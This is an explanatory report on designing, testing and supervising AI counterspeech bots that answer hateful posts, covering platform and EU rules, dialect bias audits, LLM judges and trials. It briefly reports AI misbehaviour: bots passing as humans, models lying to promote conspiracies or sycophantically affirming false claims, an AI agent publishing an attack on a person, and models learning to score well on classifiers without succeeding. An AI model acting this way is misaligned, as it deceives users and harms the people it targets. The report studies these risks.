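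People were also objecting to secret research and fake trauma, so a missing label alone might not have caused this much anger. The high success rates don't apply to counterspeech, because users of r/changemyview ask for opposing arguments, unlike people who write hateful posts. But an operator that hides its automation risks the same kind of exposure. If residents learned that "J. Miller" was a program, the person who insulted the Somali families could present himself as a victim of deception, and the families' real defenders would have to explain that they were not involved.

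### What X and EU law require

X restricts automated replies even from accounts labelled as automated. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automated replies only to people who have asked for them or clearly shown that they want them. The rules prohibit replying to posts found through keyword searches alone. Bots may send only one reply per interaction and must let people opt out. Any bot that writes replies with AI also needs X's prior written approval. X's guidance for developers adds that automated accounts must carry an "Automated" label, say in their profile who runs them, and never impersonate humans, even with approval.

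X also enforces part of this policy through its software. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that since February 2026, most programs have been able to reply to a post only if its author has mentioned or quoted the program's account. Enterprise customers are exempt from this block but must still follow the automation rules.

A bot that searched for hateful posts and replied to strangers, as the Polish one did, would therefore break X's current rules. A bot that replies only when someone tags it might be allowed. For example, a Somali resident could tag it under a post attacking her, and it could reply to her with a relevant fact that others in the thread could read. This would give her some control but also require her to draw attention to herself. A newspaper that runs its own comment section can set its own rules.

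In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required transparency since 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, and this extension covered only the marking duty.

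The duty most relevant to bots falls on providers of AI systems designed to interact directly with people. They must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. An operator that builds its own bot may count as the provider. The duty very probably covers a bot that replies in public and continues the conversation, and the Commission's draft guidelines gave social-media bots as an example. But the draft also described interaction as a two-way exchange, so it is less certain that the duty covers a bot that posts one fixed message and never replies.

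COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that organisations have a separate duty to disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The Act makes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A volunteer who edits a draft and posts it under her own name therefore probably doesn't have to label it. The exception might also cover replies that a newspaper's moderators approve, but it wouldn't remove the duty to tell people that they are interacting with a bot. The Commission's guidelines on these duties aren't legally binding, so courts may interpret the duties differently.

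### Crowding out people

Even honest bots can do harm if they post too many replies. PiunikaWeb describes how automated replies on X used to appear within seconds of popular posts, many of them repetitive and of poor quality. In a local newspaper's comments, ten prompt replies from a bot could push a neighbour's reply down the page. They could also discourage her from writing one, as some of Civilbot's bystanders reported. The thread would then contain more counterspeech but less evidence that anyone in the town cared about the families, which the author and bystanders most need to see.

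Participants in the Civilbot study advised against answering every hateful post and wanted the bot to focus on those attracting attention. Attention shouldn't be the only test, though, because attacks on small communities often get little of it. An operator could also delay the bot's reply by an hour or so and cancel it if a person responds first.

Hidden bots can also make people doubt each other. In the comments under Retraction Watch's article, one reader described knowing the members of a small Reddit group about a video game well and feeling sure they were human. Another told the reader to "double check" some of them, saying Reddit was now almost entirely bots. This is only an anecdote, but counterspeakers seem especially vulnerable to being accused of being bots, because courtesy and general appeals to decency are typical of machine-written replies. If the Somali tenant politely asks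 people to remember that her family can read their comments, someone who wants to dismiss her can call her a bot.

A volunteer who relies heavily on a drafting tool may also be accused of being a bot, with some justification. She can reduce the risk by adding a detail only she would know, such as which neighbour cleared the snow from her steps. Labelling bots would help her too, because readers would have more reason to believe an unlabelled reply came from a person. This works only if most operators label their bots, so each operator that doesn't makes human counterspeakers a little less credible.

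## When the author answers back: continuing or ending the exchange

When an author answers the system's reply, the operator should usually end the exchange or have a person take over. Private conversations with language models have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, including antisemitic ones, but the participants had agreed to talk. No published trial appears to have tested whether a second or third public reply helps.

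### Why the second reply is a different decision

An author may post an insult and forget about it until the bot replies. Once he answers, he is paying attention, and his friends may be too. Each new exchange also lengthens the thread, which can put the original insult in front of more readers. In the Polish trial, posts that the bot answered drew more replies from other people.

People who argue online eventually stop because they get bored, upset or busy. Software can keep replying indefinitely, so the operator has to set a limit on how long it continues an exchange.

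The operator can also learn from the author's answer, which may be a sincere question or an apology, though few authors apologised in the trial of perspective messages. The answer may also show that the detector made a mistake. If the Somali tenant writes, "I was quoting him," the system should withdraw its rebuke and apologise, whatever limit applies to other replies.

*Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,723 counterspeech replies that people had written on Reddit between 2019 and 2021. The hateful comment's author didn't return in 33 per cent of cases, returned without more hate in 47 per cent, and returned with more hate in 20 per cent. The study counted only replies that drew a further comment from somebody. Fewer than a third of all replies to hateful comments did, so most authors probably say nothing more.

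The author was more likely to return to the thread after replies that used "you" a lot. Hateful returns tended to follow aggressive replies, and non-hateful returns tended to follow respectful ones. These are only associations, as in other studies of existing threads.

### What private conversations achieved

The best-known evidence for continuing is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered their reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with a model. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent, even among people with entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later.

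*Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The finding still seems sound. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September reduce the main sample from 2,190 to 2,044 but leave the effect at about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

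In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied the method to beliefs closer to hate speech. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, supported the study and published it in November 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 1,224 US adults who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories to three groups. The first group discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to rely mostly on facts and not to scold. The second discussed working from home. The third did the same, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

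On a scale from 0 to 100, the debunking conversation lowered confidence in the belief by 13.1 points compared with the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the warning. The warning resembles counterspeech that condemns a post without arguing against it, so this is some evidence that facts can weaken a belief more than disapproval does when people are willing to listen.

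About five weeks later, 896 participants answered a follow-up survey, and the researchers estimate that 49 per cent of the effect remained. Attitudes to Jews didn't improve overall. They improved by 7.3 points among the 266 participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably, but a simple comparison of the groups at follow-up found no significant difference.

The study also helps explain why someone might want to tailor a second reply. Participants' reasons for their beliefs varied so much that no set of fixed messages could answer them all. Of the claims they made in support of the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of the US population, 60 per cent were each made by only one participant.

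### Why public threads are different

The participants had volunteered for research, explained their reasons when asked and talked with nobody watching, so they could change their minds without losing face. The man who insulted the Somali families hasn't asked for a debate, and his friends will see if he concedes a point. His answers may be meant for them rather than for the system.

Both studies also measured a different outcome, what people said they believed, and someone can become less sure of a theory and still insult the people it accuses. In the Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues, for example, talking to a chatbot didn't significantly reduce people's toxicity afterwards. Rabb and colleagues also found smaller effects among the participants with the most antisemitic beliefs, who are presumably among the most likely to post hate. They add that some people may think a debunking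 chatbot is part of the conspiracy. An uninvited bot would probably strengthen that suspicion.

An operator could get closer to the conditions of these studies by moving the conversation out of the thread. The system's last public message could link to a private chat, such as the one on Rabb and colleagues' public website. Few people would probably accept, as in the Reddit experiment, but those who did would have chosen to talk, and the Somali families wouldn't have to read the argument.

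A model can persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths, so a longer conversation isn't good in itself. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories, so an operator should include that instruction.

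The model may also start agreeing with the author's false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven language models in which the same false statement came up repeatedly within a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of responses affirmed it. At the higher rate, if each response were independent, a model that replied five times would affirm the statement at least once in 48 per cent of conversations. An author who keeps insisting that every Somali sponges off others could take a screenshot of a single such reply.

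### Training a model for what happens next

Most systems generate a reply without any estimate of how the author will react to it. Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, tried to train models for two outcomes, a civil conversation after the reply and the author's return without more hate. They scored the incivility of the conversation that follows a reply as

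S = αU − (1 − α)C.

To get U, they take the square root of each user's number of uncivil comments and add up the results. C is the same sum for civil comments, and α, which they set at 0.8, gives more weight to the uncivil ones. If one person posts four insults and another posts one civil comment, U is 2, C is 1 and S is 1.4. If the four insults come from four different people, U is 4, C is still 1 and S is 3.0. The formula therefore penalises a pile-on more heavily than a single persistent abuser, although a target may find the abuser more frightening.

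The researchers first trained two classifiers on Reddit conversations. Given a hateful comment and a reply, one predicts whether the level of incivility will be low, medium or high, and the other predicts whether the author will return and, if so, whether with more hate. They then tried four ways of steering Llama 2 7B, a small, old model:

- They asked for a reply that would lead to the desired outcome.
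- They generated five or ten replies and kept the one with the best prediction.
- They fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on real replies that had preceded the desired outcome.
- They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives a reward based on the classifier's prediction and gradually changes to earn more. A penalty kept its wording close to the original model's.

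The table shows how often the classifiers predicted success on 2,843 test cases. Except for the plain request and the crowdworkers' replies, each figure is for the version designed for that outcome.

| Method | Low incivility | Return without hate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23% | 18% |
| Request naming the outcome | 54% | 45% |
| Best of ten such replies | 86% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 18% | 35% |
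| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 62% |
| Replies by crowdworkers | 27% | 37% |

These results are predictions of how people would react, because Hong and colleagues thought it arguably unethical to post the replies. The classifiers that judged the replies had also been used to select or reward them, and a model can learn to score well on a classifier without learning to calm anyone. The classifiers were also weak. When the incivility classifier was tested on real conversations, only 32 per cent of those it predicted would have low incivility did. The researchers point to earlier work in which similar classifiers were better at choosing which of two replies would lead to a more civil conversation.

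Two graduate assistants also judged 50 replies from each of three versions, and their ranking contradicted the classifier's. They thought that 54 per cent of the best-of-ten replies would be effective, 72 per cent of those produced after reinforcement learning, and 80 per cent of those from a model fine-tuned on the CONAN dataset. The classifier had predicted that only 23 per cent of the fine-tuned model's replies would lead to low incivility. Many of the best-of-ten replies were letters, essays or scripts for several speakers, which are unsuitable for a thread.

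The choice of reward matters even if the predictions improve. For the author's behaviour, the model earned 2 points for a return without hate, 1 for no return and 0 for a hateful return. A reply that brought half the authors back politely and half back with more abuse would earn the same average reward as one after which none returned. The Somali families would surely prefer that none returned. An operator who trains a model this way should give a higher reward for no return, or the system will learn to risk more abuse of the target for the chance of a polite reply.

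### A bot built to keep people arguing

Marcus Hutchins built a bot to waste harassers' time by drawing them into long quarrels. In a video that Tech Times describes, he argued that ignoring trolls leaves them free to look for someone more easily hurt. When a nasty comment appeared under one of his posts, he read the user's account history. If the user looked like a serial harasser, he added the account to a watchlist, and a model on his own computer answered the account's later replies. The model's instructions described it as "a calm, confident human being" who should be as annoying as possible while keeping the troll engaged.

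Hutchins tested the bot for three days in 2026. One user reportedly spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it, and the account went private after Hutchins revealed what he had done. Another kept arguing even after Hutchins told him he was talking to a bot.

These anecdotes show that software can hold some harassers' attention, but not that anyone else received less abuse. The user may have spent those 20 minutes arguing with the bot instead of attacking other people, or he may have attacked them as much as usual. He may even have left angrier and looking for someone to take it out on. To find out, someone would have to compare what watchlisted users post elsewhere with what similar users post when the bot leaves them alone.

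Hutchins's design has two advantages over a typical counterspeech system. A person reads the account's history before the bot starts, and Hutchins was answering abuse aimed at himself, so the risk of provoking more was his own. But a watchlist makes each mistake last. An ordinary system that misjudges a joke in African American English (AAE) sends one undeserved rebuke, whereas this bot would answer everything the writer said to Hutchins with replies meant to annoy the writer. The writer's irritated responses would then look like proof that he belonged on the list.

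Bystanders get little from such an exchange. In a newspaper's comments, readers looking for news about the housing would have to scroll past a quarrel that one side is prolonging on purpose, and the families would find the insult still being discussed the next day.

### When the target pays for the exchange

An author who can't hurt a bot may turn on the people it defends. He might repeat the insult, search for a Somali neighbour's profile and write to her, or go to a building named in a news story. The longer the system argues with him, the more chances he has to target people who never chose to be part of the argument.

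It is unknown how often authors retaliate against the account that replied. Song and colleagues counted how often authors returned with hateful comments, but not whom those comments attacked. In the trial of perspective messages, the researchers combined answers that repeated the xenophobic message and answers that attacked the replying account into one count. Neither dataset would include private messages or offline threats, so the lack of recorded retaliation isn't evidence that it is rare.

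Operators can reduce the risk without waiting for better data. The system should never tag or name an individual target who hasn't asked for help. A local Somali association, for example, could decide in advance whether it wants the system to reply more than once, and anyone under attack should be able to stop an exchange with a single click. Operators should refer threats to a moderator, and perhaps the police, instead of having the system send another message about empathy.

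Someone must also be able to stop the system quickly. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an AI agent that its operator had set up to work on scientific software. The agent published an attack on the blog's author, and the operator let it run for six more days and did not later explain why. Although this wasn't counterspeech, it is a good reason to build the limit into the software instead of relying on the operator to notice a problem.

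### Three rules applied to one thread

Suppose the system replies to the man who wants to send the Somali families back, "Think of the last time a stranger online decided what you were like. These families are reading this today." He answers, "My sister's been on that list six years. Who's thinking about her?" The system replies that six years is a long wait and that his sister deserves an explanation from the council. He writes back, "They jumped the queue. Parasites, the lot of them." The system replies that anyone with evidence of queue-jumping should take it to the council. He then suggests asking "the one in flat 14", who he says is also on the site.

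| Stopping rule | What ends the exchange | Replies posted |
|---|---|---|
| One reply per author | The system's first reply | 1 |
| Stop at a hateful answer | "Parasites, the lot of them" | 2 |
| Stop when the author singles someone out | The comment about flat 14 | 3 |

Limiting the system to one reply gives the author the least to react to, but it leaves his complaint about his sister unanswered. That complaint was the most promising moment in the thread, because he had stopped talking about Somalis and mentioned a real grievance. Under the rule about hateful answers, the system can respond to the complaint and stop once he returns to insults. Stopping only when he singles someone out is too late, because by then a tenant has lost her anonymity. The system should alert a moderator to hide that comment and contact her, even if it has already stopped replying.

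The rule about hateful answers can be unfair because it depends on the detector. If the author wrote about his sister in AAE, the detector might misclassify his frustration as hate and end the exchange, while an author with the same complaint in standard English would get a sympathetic reply. A fixed limit on the number of replies treats both authors alike. A sensible compromise is to send one automatic reply, then have a person read any answer and decide whether to write a second.

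Ending the exchange does let the person who wrote "Parasites" have the last word, and bystanders may think that person won the argument. Nobody has measured how much this matters. Instead of replying again, a newspaper can hide the comment or close the thread, and a charity can report the comment.

Whichever limit the operator chooses, the software has to count replies by author and by thread. If it counts by post, the detector will treat an author's reply such as "Parasites, the lot of them" as a new hateful comment, and the system will send another first reply. If the author is also a bot, the two programs could keep answering each other for hours.

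## Testing the system before release and supervising it afterwards

Before release, an operator can find many of a system's faults by giving it posts that mean the same thing in different dialects and comparing the results. To learn whether the replies calm or provoke people, the operator needs a randomised trial with real readers. A small trial can reveal serious harm but will probably miss a modest benefit. Testing has to continue after release because models, detectors and local arguments all change.

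### Writing the same post in two dialects

The simplest way to test whether the detector treats dialects equally is to run it on two comments that have the same meaning but differ in dialect, such as "They be working two jobs and don't bother nobody" and "They usually work two jobs and don't bother anybody." If it marks only the first as hateful, dialect is the likely cause. With a few hundred such pairs, some harmless and some hateful, the operator can test the detector and then the system's replies.

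It is hard to write pairs of test messages that differ only in dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a collection of tweets in African American English (AAE) that crowdworkers had rewritten in Standard American English (SAE). Hofmann and colleagues had used this collection to measure covert dialect bias. The workers were told to expand abbreviations, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, so the SAE versions are also more formal. The workers also often removed swear words they had been told to keep. A model that prefers the SAE version may therefore be reacting to its politeness, which could have exaggerated some of the bias that Hofmann and colleagues found.

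The AAE and SAE versions of each comment should be equally informal, with the same swearing and the same typing mistakes. Harvey and colleagues consider text from speakers of the dialect to be the gold standard. A newspaper could pay AAE speakers to write comments as they would under a housing story, and have a second AAE speaker check that each SAE version means the same thing. The second speaker would reject "They have been paid that deposit" as a match for "They been paid that deposit."

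Machine-generated dialect is cheaper but a weak substitute. Language models tend to exaggerate a dialect, sometimes into caricature. Harvey and colleagues instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that inserts grammatical features from a database compiled by linguists. It adds each feature with a fixed probability, such as 30 per cent for a rare one. Many of its Chicano English sentences were identical to the originals, while some Appalachian sentences had so many changes that the researchers discarded them and tried again.

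The program also does not change vocabulary. This is a serious gap for hate-speech detection, because Harris and colleagues found that swear words affected detectors' classifications of AAE much more than grammar did. A detector could pass a test on machine-generated AAE and still flag a friendly comment containing a reclaimed slur, so such a test is useful only as a first check.

### A dialect audit of Amazon's shopping assistant

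Harvey and colleagues divide an audit into five steps: choose the system, collect realistic messages, rewrite them in several dialects, collect the answers and compare their quality. They tried this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They turned Amazon's published example questions into 720 versions in SAE and five other varieties of English, some without punctuation or with added typing errors.

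Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to questions in SAE. Much of the trouble came from the omission of "is", which AAE and Singaporean English allow, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 (6 per cent) incorrectly. When otherwise identical questions left it out, Rufus failed on 25 of 36 (69 per cent) by searching for other products instead of answering.

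A finding like this is more useful than an average score because the developer can see what to fix. The operator of a counterspeech system could run the same test with "She my neighbour" and "She's my neighbour", or with "They parasites" and "They're parasites". The versions with typing errors matter too, because people who are angry or using a phone rarely write clean sentences.

The researchers didn't need access to Amazon's code, so outsiders could audit a counterspeech system the same way. But to test a public bot, a local Somali association would have to post hateful messages to trigger it. The operator should give such groups a private copy to test.

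Harvey and colleagues point out that a good answer depends on the system's purpose. A shopping assistant that refuses to answer has failed, whereas a tutoring program may be right to withhold a solution. A counterspeech system should stay silent when a post is harmless and should usually reply when it is hateful. The operator should record the correct outcome for each pair before running the test, or they will be tempted to excuse the system's mistakes.

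### How many posts the test needs

Because false positives are rare, a small test can't compare them reliably. Suppose the detector's false positive rate is 1 per cent in SAE and 2 per cent in AAE. With 200 harmless posts in each dialect, the operator would expect two mistakes in SAE and four in AAE, a difference that chance could easily produce. The number of posts needed in each dialect is roughly

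n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the rates were equal, the test would still find a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real difference between p₁ and p₂ four times in five. For rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the formula gives about 2,300 harmless posts in each dialect.

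| Rates to tell apart | Harmless posts needed in each dialect |
|---|---|
| 1% and 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |

The formula assumes two unrelated sets of posts. Matched pairs require fewer posts when the detector tends to make the same mistakes in both versions. In the best case, about 800 pairs would be enough to distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from 2 per cent. Even so, if each AAE version took two minutes to write, 800 would take about 27 hours, not counting the second speaker's checks.

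A charity could start with a smaller test (see the last row of the table). Detectors make many more mistakes on difficult harmless posts, such as those that quote an insult to object to it, so about 300 of these in each dialect could reveal a large gap in error rates between dialects. This test wouldn't measure how often the detector errs on ordinary posts, which requires a random sample of real comments labelled by people who know the dialect.

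The operator should repeat the comparison for the groups that hateful posts attack, counting missed attacks and refusals as well as false positives. Comparing ten groups in pairs gives 45 comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance alone. If a gap is surprising, the operator should therefore collect more posts about that group before changing the system.

### Comparing the replies

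The operator should then have the model answer the hateful half of each pair several times, because the wording of its replies will vary. People can count refusals, repeated insults and factual claims that no source supports. They can also judge whether each reply addresses what the author meant and whether it sounds condescending.

The same people should rate the replies to both versions so that differences between raters, a weakness of the study by Fleisig and colleagues, don't affect the comparison. It also helps to replace the original post with a neutral summary, such as "The author says Somalis get every new apartment and should leave." If the raters can't see which dialect the post was in, any consistent difference in their scores must come from the replies.

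### Language models as judges

Rating thousands of replies is slow and unpleasant, so many developers ask a language model to do it. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, from November 2026, gives good reason to be careful. It compared 12 openly available models with experts who had scored up to 1,400 human-written replies on relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and whether the reply could be used without editing. It tested three ways of asking each model about each quality, making 144 combinations.

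They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two judges agree on 60 per cent of replies, and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, kappa is 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.2. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. (For the scores, the researchers used a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

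The best of the 144 combinations reached only 0.19, for coherence. The models were somewhat better at ranking replies than at scoring them, with rank correlations of up to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. No combination did clearly better than random scoring at judging whether a reply was usable as it stood, which matters most to an operator. Four of the models gave every reply the same score in nearly all their tests.

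Adding a second model as a check could give false reassurance. When choosing the more coherent of two replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B agreed strongly with each other (0.76), but OLMo agreed much less with the experts (0.21). Two models can misjudge counterspeech in the same way, perhaps because they were trained on similar text.

Some of the disagreement may come from the experts. They gave about 95 per cent of the replies one of the two lowest scores for coherence, which seems harsh and leaves little variation for a model to match. The researchers also left out closed models and cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with experts more closely than open models did. The leading models of late 2026 may be better judges. An operator can check this by having people rate a couple of hundred replies and comparing their ratings with the model's, separately for each dialect.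 The separate comparison matters because the reward models tested by Mire and colleagues were less accurate on AAE text.

Until a model passes such a test, it is best used to sort replies for human review. The study suggests that disagreement between models might help identify the replies that most need a person's attention. People would still have to check some of the replies on which the models agree, because mistakes the models share would otherwise go unnoticed.

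### A small randomised trial

Even the best ratings can't show how users who write hateful posts will react to a reply. Before full release, the operator should run a trial that randomly assigns these users to receive replies or no replies, and keep each user in the same group throughout. Where users often meet in the same threads, as they do under local news, it may be better to randomise whole stories, so that users in the group without replies don't read the bot's replies to other people. That design usually needs more users.

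Four outcomes matter, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on another.

The first outcome to measure is what authors do after receiving a reply. The operator should count their deletions and later hateful posts over several weeks. It should also count all their later posts, because a drop in hateful posts may only mean that some people are posting less. The analysis should include authors who leave the site, since excluding them would hide the possibility that replies drive people to another forum.

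The second is hostility in the thread. The operator should count insults to the bot separately from new attacks on the Somali families. Neither the trial of perspective messages nor the Polish trial counted them separately.

Harm to targets is harder to see because some of it happens in private messages or at their homes. The operator could give residents a confidential way to report it and ask a local Somali association to read a sample of threads from both groups. Its members could say whether the replies made them feel defended or more exposed.

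To measure bystanders' views, the operator could show some readers a thread with the bot's reply and others the same thread without it, then survey both groups. The survey should ask what they think of the hateful comment and of Somalis, and whether they would answer such a comment themselves, since a bot's reply can make people feel they don't have to.

A local newspaper may struggle to find enough authors for a trial. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, perspective messages raised deletions from 5.1 to 8.7 per cent. By the formula above, a trial would need about 775 authors in each group to detect that improvement with 80 per cent power. It would need about 200 in each group to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of authors who attack the target again. A small trial is therefore mainly a safety test, and finding no harm would not prove that there is none.

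This is especially true of rare events. If none of 200 authors who got a reply threatens a resident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, because when an event never occurs in n cases, the upper end of the 95 per cent range is about 3/n. At that rate, if a system replied to 5,000 authors a year, about 75 of them would threaten a resident.

The operator should tell readers that a trial is running, because secret research caused anger on Reddit. Moderators should remove threats in both groups, so that nobody goes unprotected for the sake of the comparison.

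### How a biased score can invent an escalation

Most trials use software to measure hostility, and software that overrates the toxicity of AAE can make a calm thread look hostile. In Ghimire's test of toxic-bert, the average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE. Suppose that AAE speakers write 10 per cent of the comments in threads without a bot's reply, but 40 per cent in threads with one, because the reply encourages them to defend their Somali neighbours. If SAE speakers write the rest and every comment scores the average for its dialect, the thread average rises from 0.163 to 0.202. The operator would see a 24 per cent increase in measured toxicity although nobody had become more hostile.

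Randomisation doesn't prevent this mistake, because the reply changed who took part. The opposite mistake is worse. If the bot's replies annoyed AAE speakers so much that they left, the average score would fall, and the operator would probably report that the system had calmed the discussion.

Tracking the same authors over time reduces the problem, since the bias affects their earlier and later posts alike. It doesn't remove the problem, because people write differently for different audiences. An author might use SAE in a comment on the news and AAE with friends who join the thread to support him.

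Newer models show a similar bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, label 20 short messages in both dialects for toxicity and anger. On average, the models labelled the AAE versions toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. The gap for anger appeared in all 19 models, though it was statistically significant in only nine, and the gap for toxicity appeared in 18. The AAE versions were created artificially by adding features from a list, so the size of the gap for real AAE is uncertain. But the direction was so consistent that switching models is unlikely to solve the problem. Törnberg also warns that the usual check, comparing a small sample of the model's labels with people's, probably wouldn't reveal the bias.

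A better check is to score the matched pairs from the first test. If the AAE versions score higher, the operator can estimate how much of an apparent escalation could be false. In the trial, people who know both dialects should label a random sample of comments without knowing which threads got a reply. They should look for specific acts, such as a threat or an insult to a group, because "toxicity" is too vague. The operator should report the results separately for each dialect.

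### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the toxicity scorer that Bär and colleagues used in their trial on X, is shutting down. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, will run the service until 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. One fault it describes is that Perspective could label counterspeech hateful. This matters especially in a trial, because if ten neighbours follow the bot's example and object to the attack, their comments may count as ten more hateful ones. Perspective's errors also varied by language. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

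Jigsaw also retrained the model without clearly labelling the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. An operator who scored comments in January and again in June could have mistaken the effect of such an update for a real drop in toxicity. Operators can avoid this error by keeping the comments and scoring them all at once with a single version.

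Replacements for Perspective have similar problems. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name ending in "latest", so the model can change while the name stays the same. The researchers recommend open models with fixed version numbers, alongside human labels where possible. For past studies, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but these won't help an operator score new comments.

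### Automatic posting, approval or drafts

After testing, the operator has to decide how much to leave to the software. The survey and interviews by Mun and colleagues show which designs people like, but did not test which ones work. Among ordinary users, the most popular idea was a bot that posts relevant facts, which 66 per cent liked. This is also one of the riskier designs, since models invent facts and public corrections can backfire. More than 80 per cent of those surveyed were white and heterosexual, so the results are weak evidence of the preferences of people whom racist or homophobic posts attack.

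The experienced counterspeakers worried more about losing their authenticity and their sense of responsibility. One warned that a reply "loses all credibility" if people discover that a bot wrote it. Another compared automated counterspeech with petitions, which have become so common that people sign one and feel they have done enough. One survey participant welcomed the "plausible deniability" of being able to blame the AI if something went wrong. That attitude is a risk for operators, because a reviewer who shares it has less reason to read carefully.

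Some of the experienced counterspeakers wanted software to find hateful posts but leave the rest to them. This arrangement deserves more attention because finding posts is slow work, and a person who writes every reply is likely to notice when the detector has flagged a harmless post. The detector would still influence which groups the counterspeakers defended.

Drafting tools expose the person who posts the reply to abuse that would otherwise go to a bot. With an approval step, the reply can appear under the newspaper's name instead, so approval is the sensible minimum for tailored replies in the operator's name. Drafts suit volunteers who already want to speak and understand the risk. Automatic posting is defensible only for fixed messages that have passed the tests above, and only where the platform allows it.

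### Reviewers who approve by habit

Approval works only if the reviewer reads the draft properly. Someone who handles 100 drafts an hour has 36 seconds to read each thread, understand the post and check the reply. At that speed, a reviewer can easily approve a fluent reply with an exact but false figure. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021), in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, quote a GPT-2 reply to a claim that Muslims were invading the country. The reply put the United Kingdom's Muslim population in 2016 at 16,938,000. The real number was just above three million, so the reply exaggerated it more than fivefold and supported the claim it was meant to counter.

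Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers approve counterspeech by habit, but an operator can measure it by adding deliberately bad drafts to the queue. These might contain a false figure, a repeated slur or a rebuke to a harmless post. If a reviewer approves three out of ten, they are probably approving bad genuine drafts too. The software must block the test drafts from being published even if a reviewer approves them.

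In the Polish trial, reviewers rejected about a third of GPT-4's drafts. A newer model should need fewer rejections, but an operator whose reviewers reject only 1 per cent should check whether the drafts are that good or the reviewers have stopped reading them.

Mun and colleagues recommend checklists, explanations of the software's output and deliberate delays to discourage people from relying too much on the software. For example, the screen could hide the draft reply until the reviewer has selected the group that the post attacks. If the reviewer can't find one, the software has probably flagged the post by mistake. Such steps take time, so the operator may have to answer fewer posts.

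Even a careful reviewer who doesn't know the dialect can misread a post in the same way as the model, and will then approve the model's reply because it seems to make sense.

Reviewers need a button that sends a post to a colleague who speaks African American English (AAE), with no penalty for using it. Because people often don't realise they have misunderstood something, AAE speakers should also recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody queried. The operator should pay these speakers and employ more than one, since speakers of the same dialect also disagree with each other.

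### When to stop

After release, the operator should repeat the earlier tests on a smaller scale. A system that was accurate in spring may fail in autumn when residents start arguing about a new subject, as the Polish detector did when a dispute over grain began. The operator should rerun the matched posts after every change to the model, the detector or the instructions, and also every month if an outside company can change the model without notice.

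Leaving a random one in ten flagged posts unanswered also helps show whether the system is increasing hostility. A rise only in answered threads is probably caused by the system, while a rise in both answered and unanswered threads is probably caused by the news. Moderators can still hide the worst of the unanswered posts.

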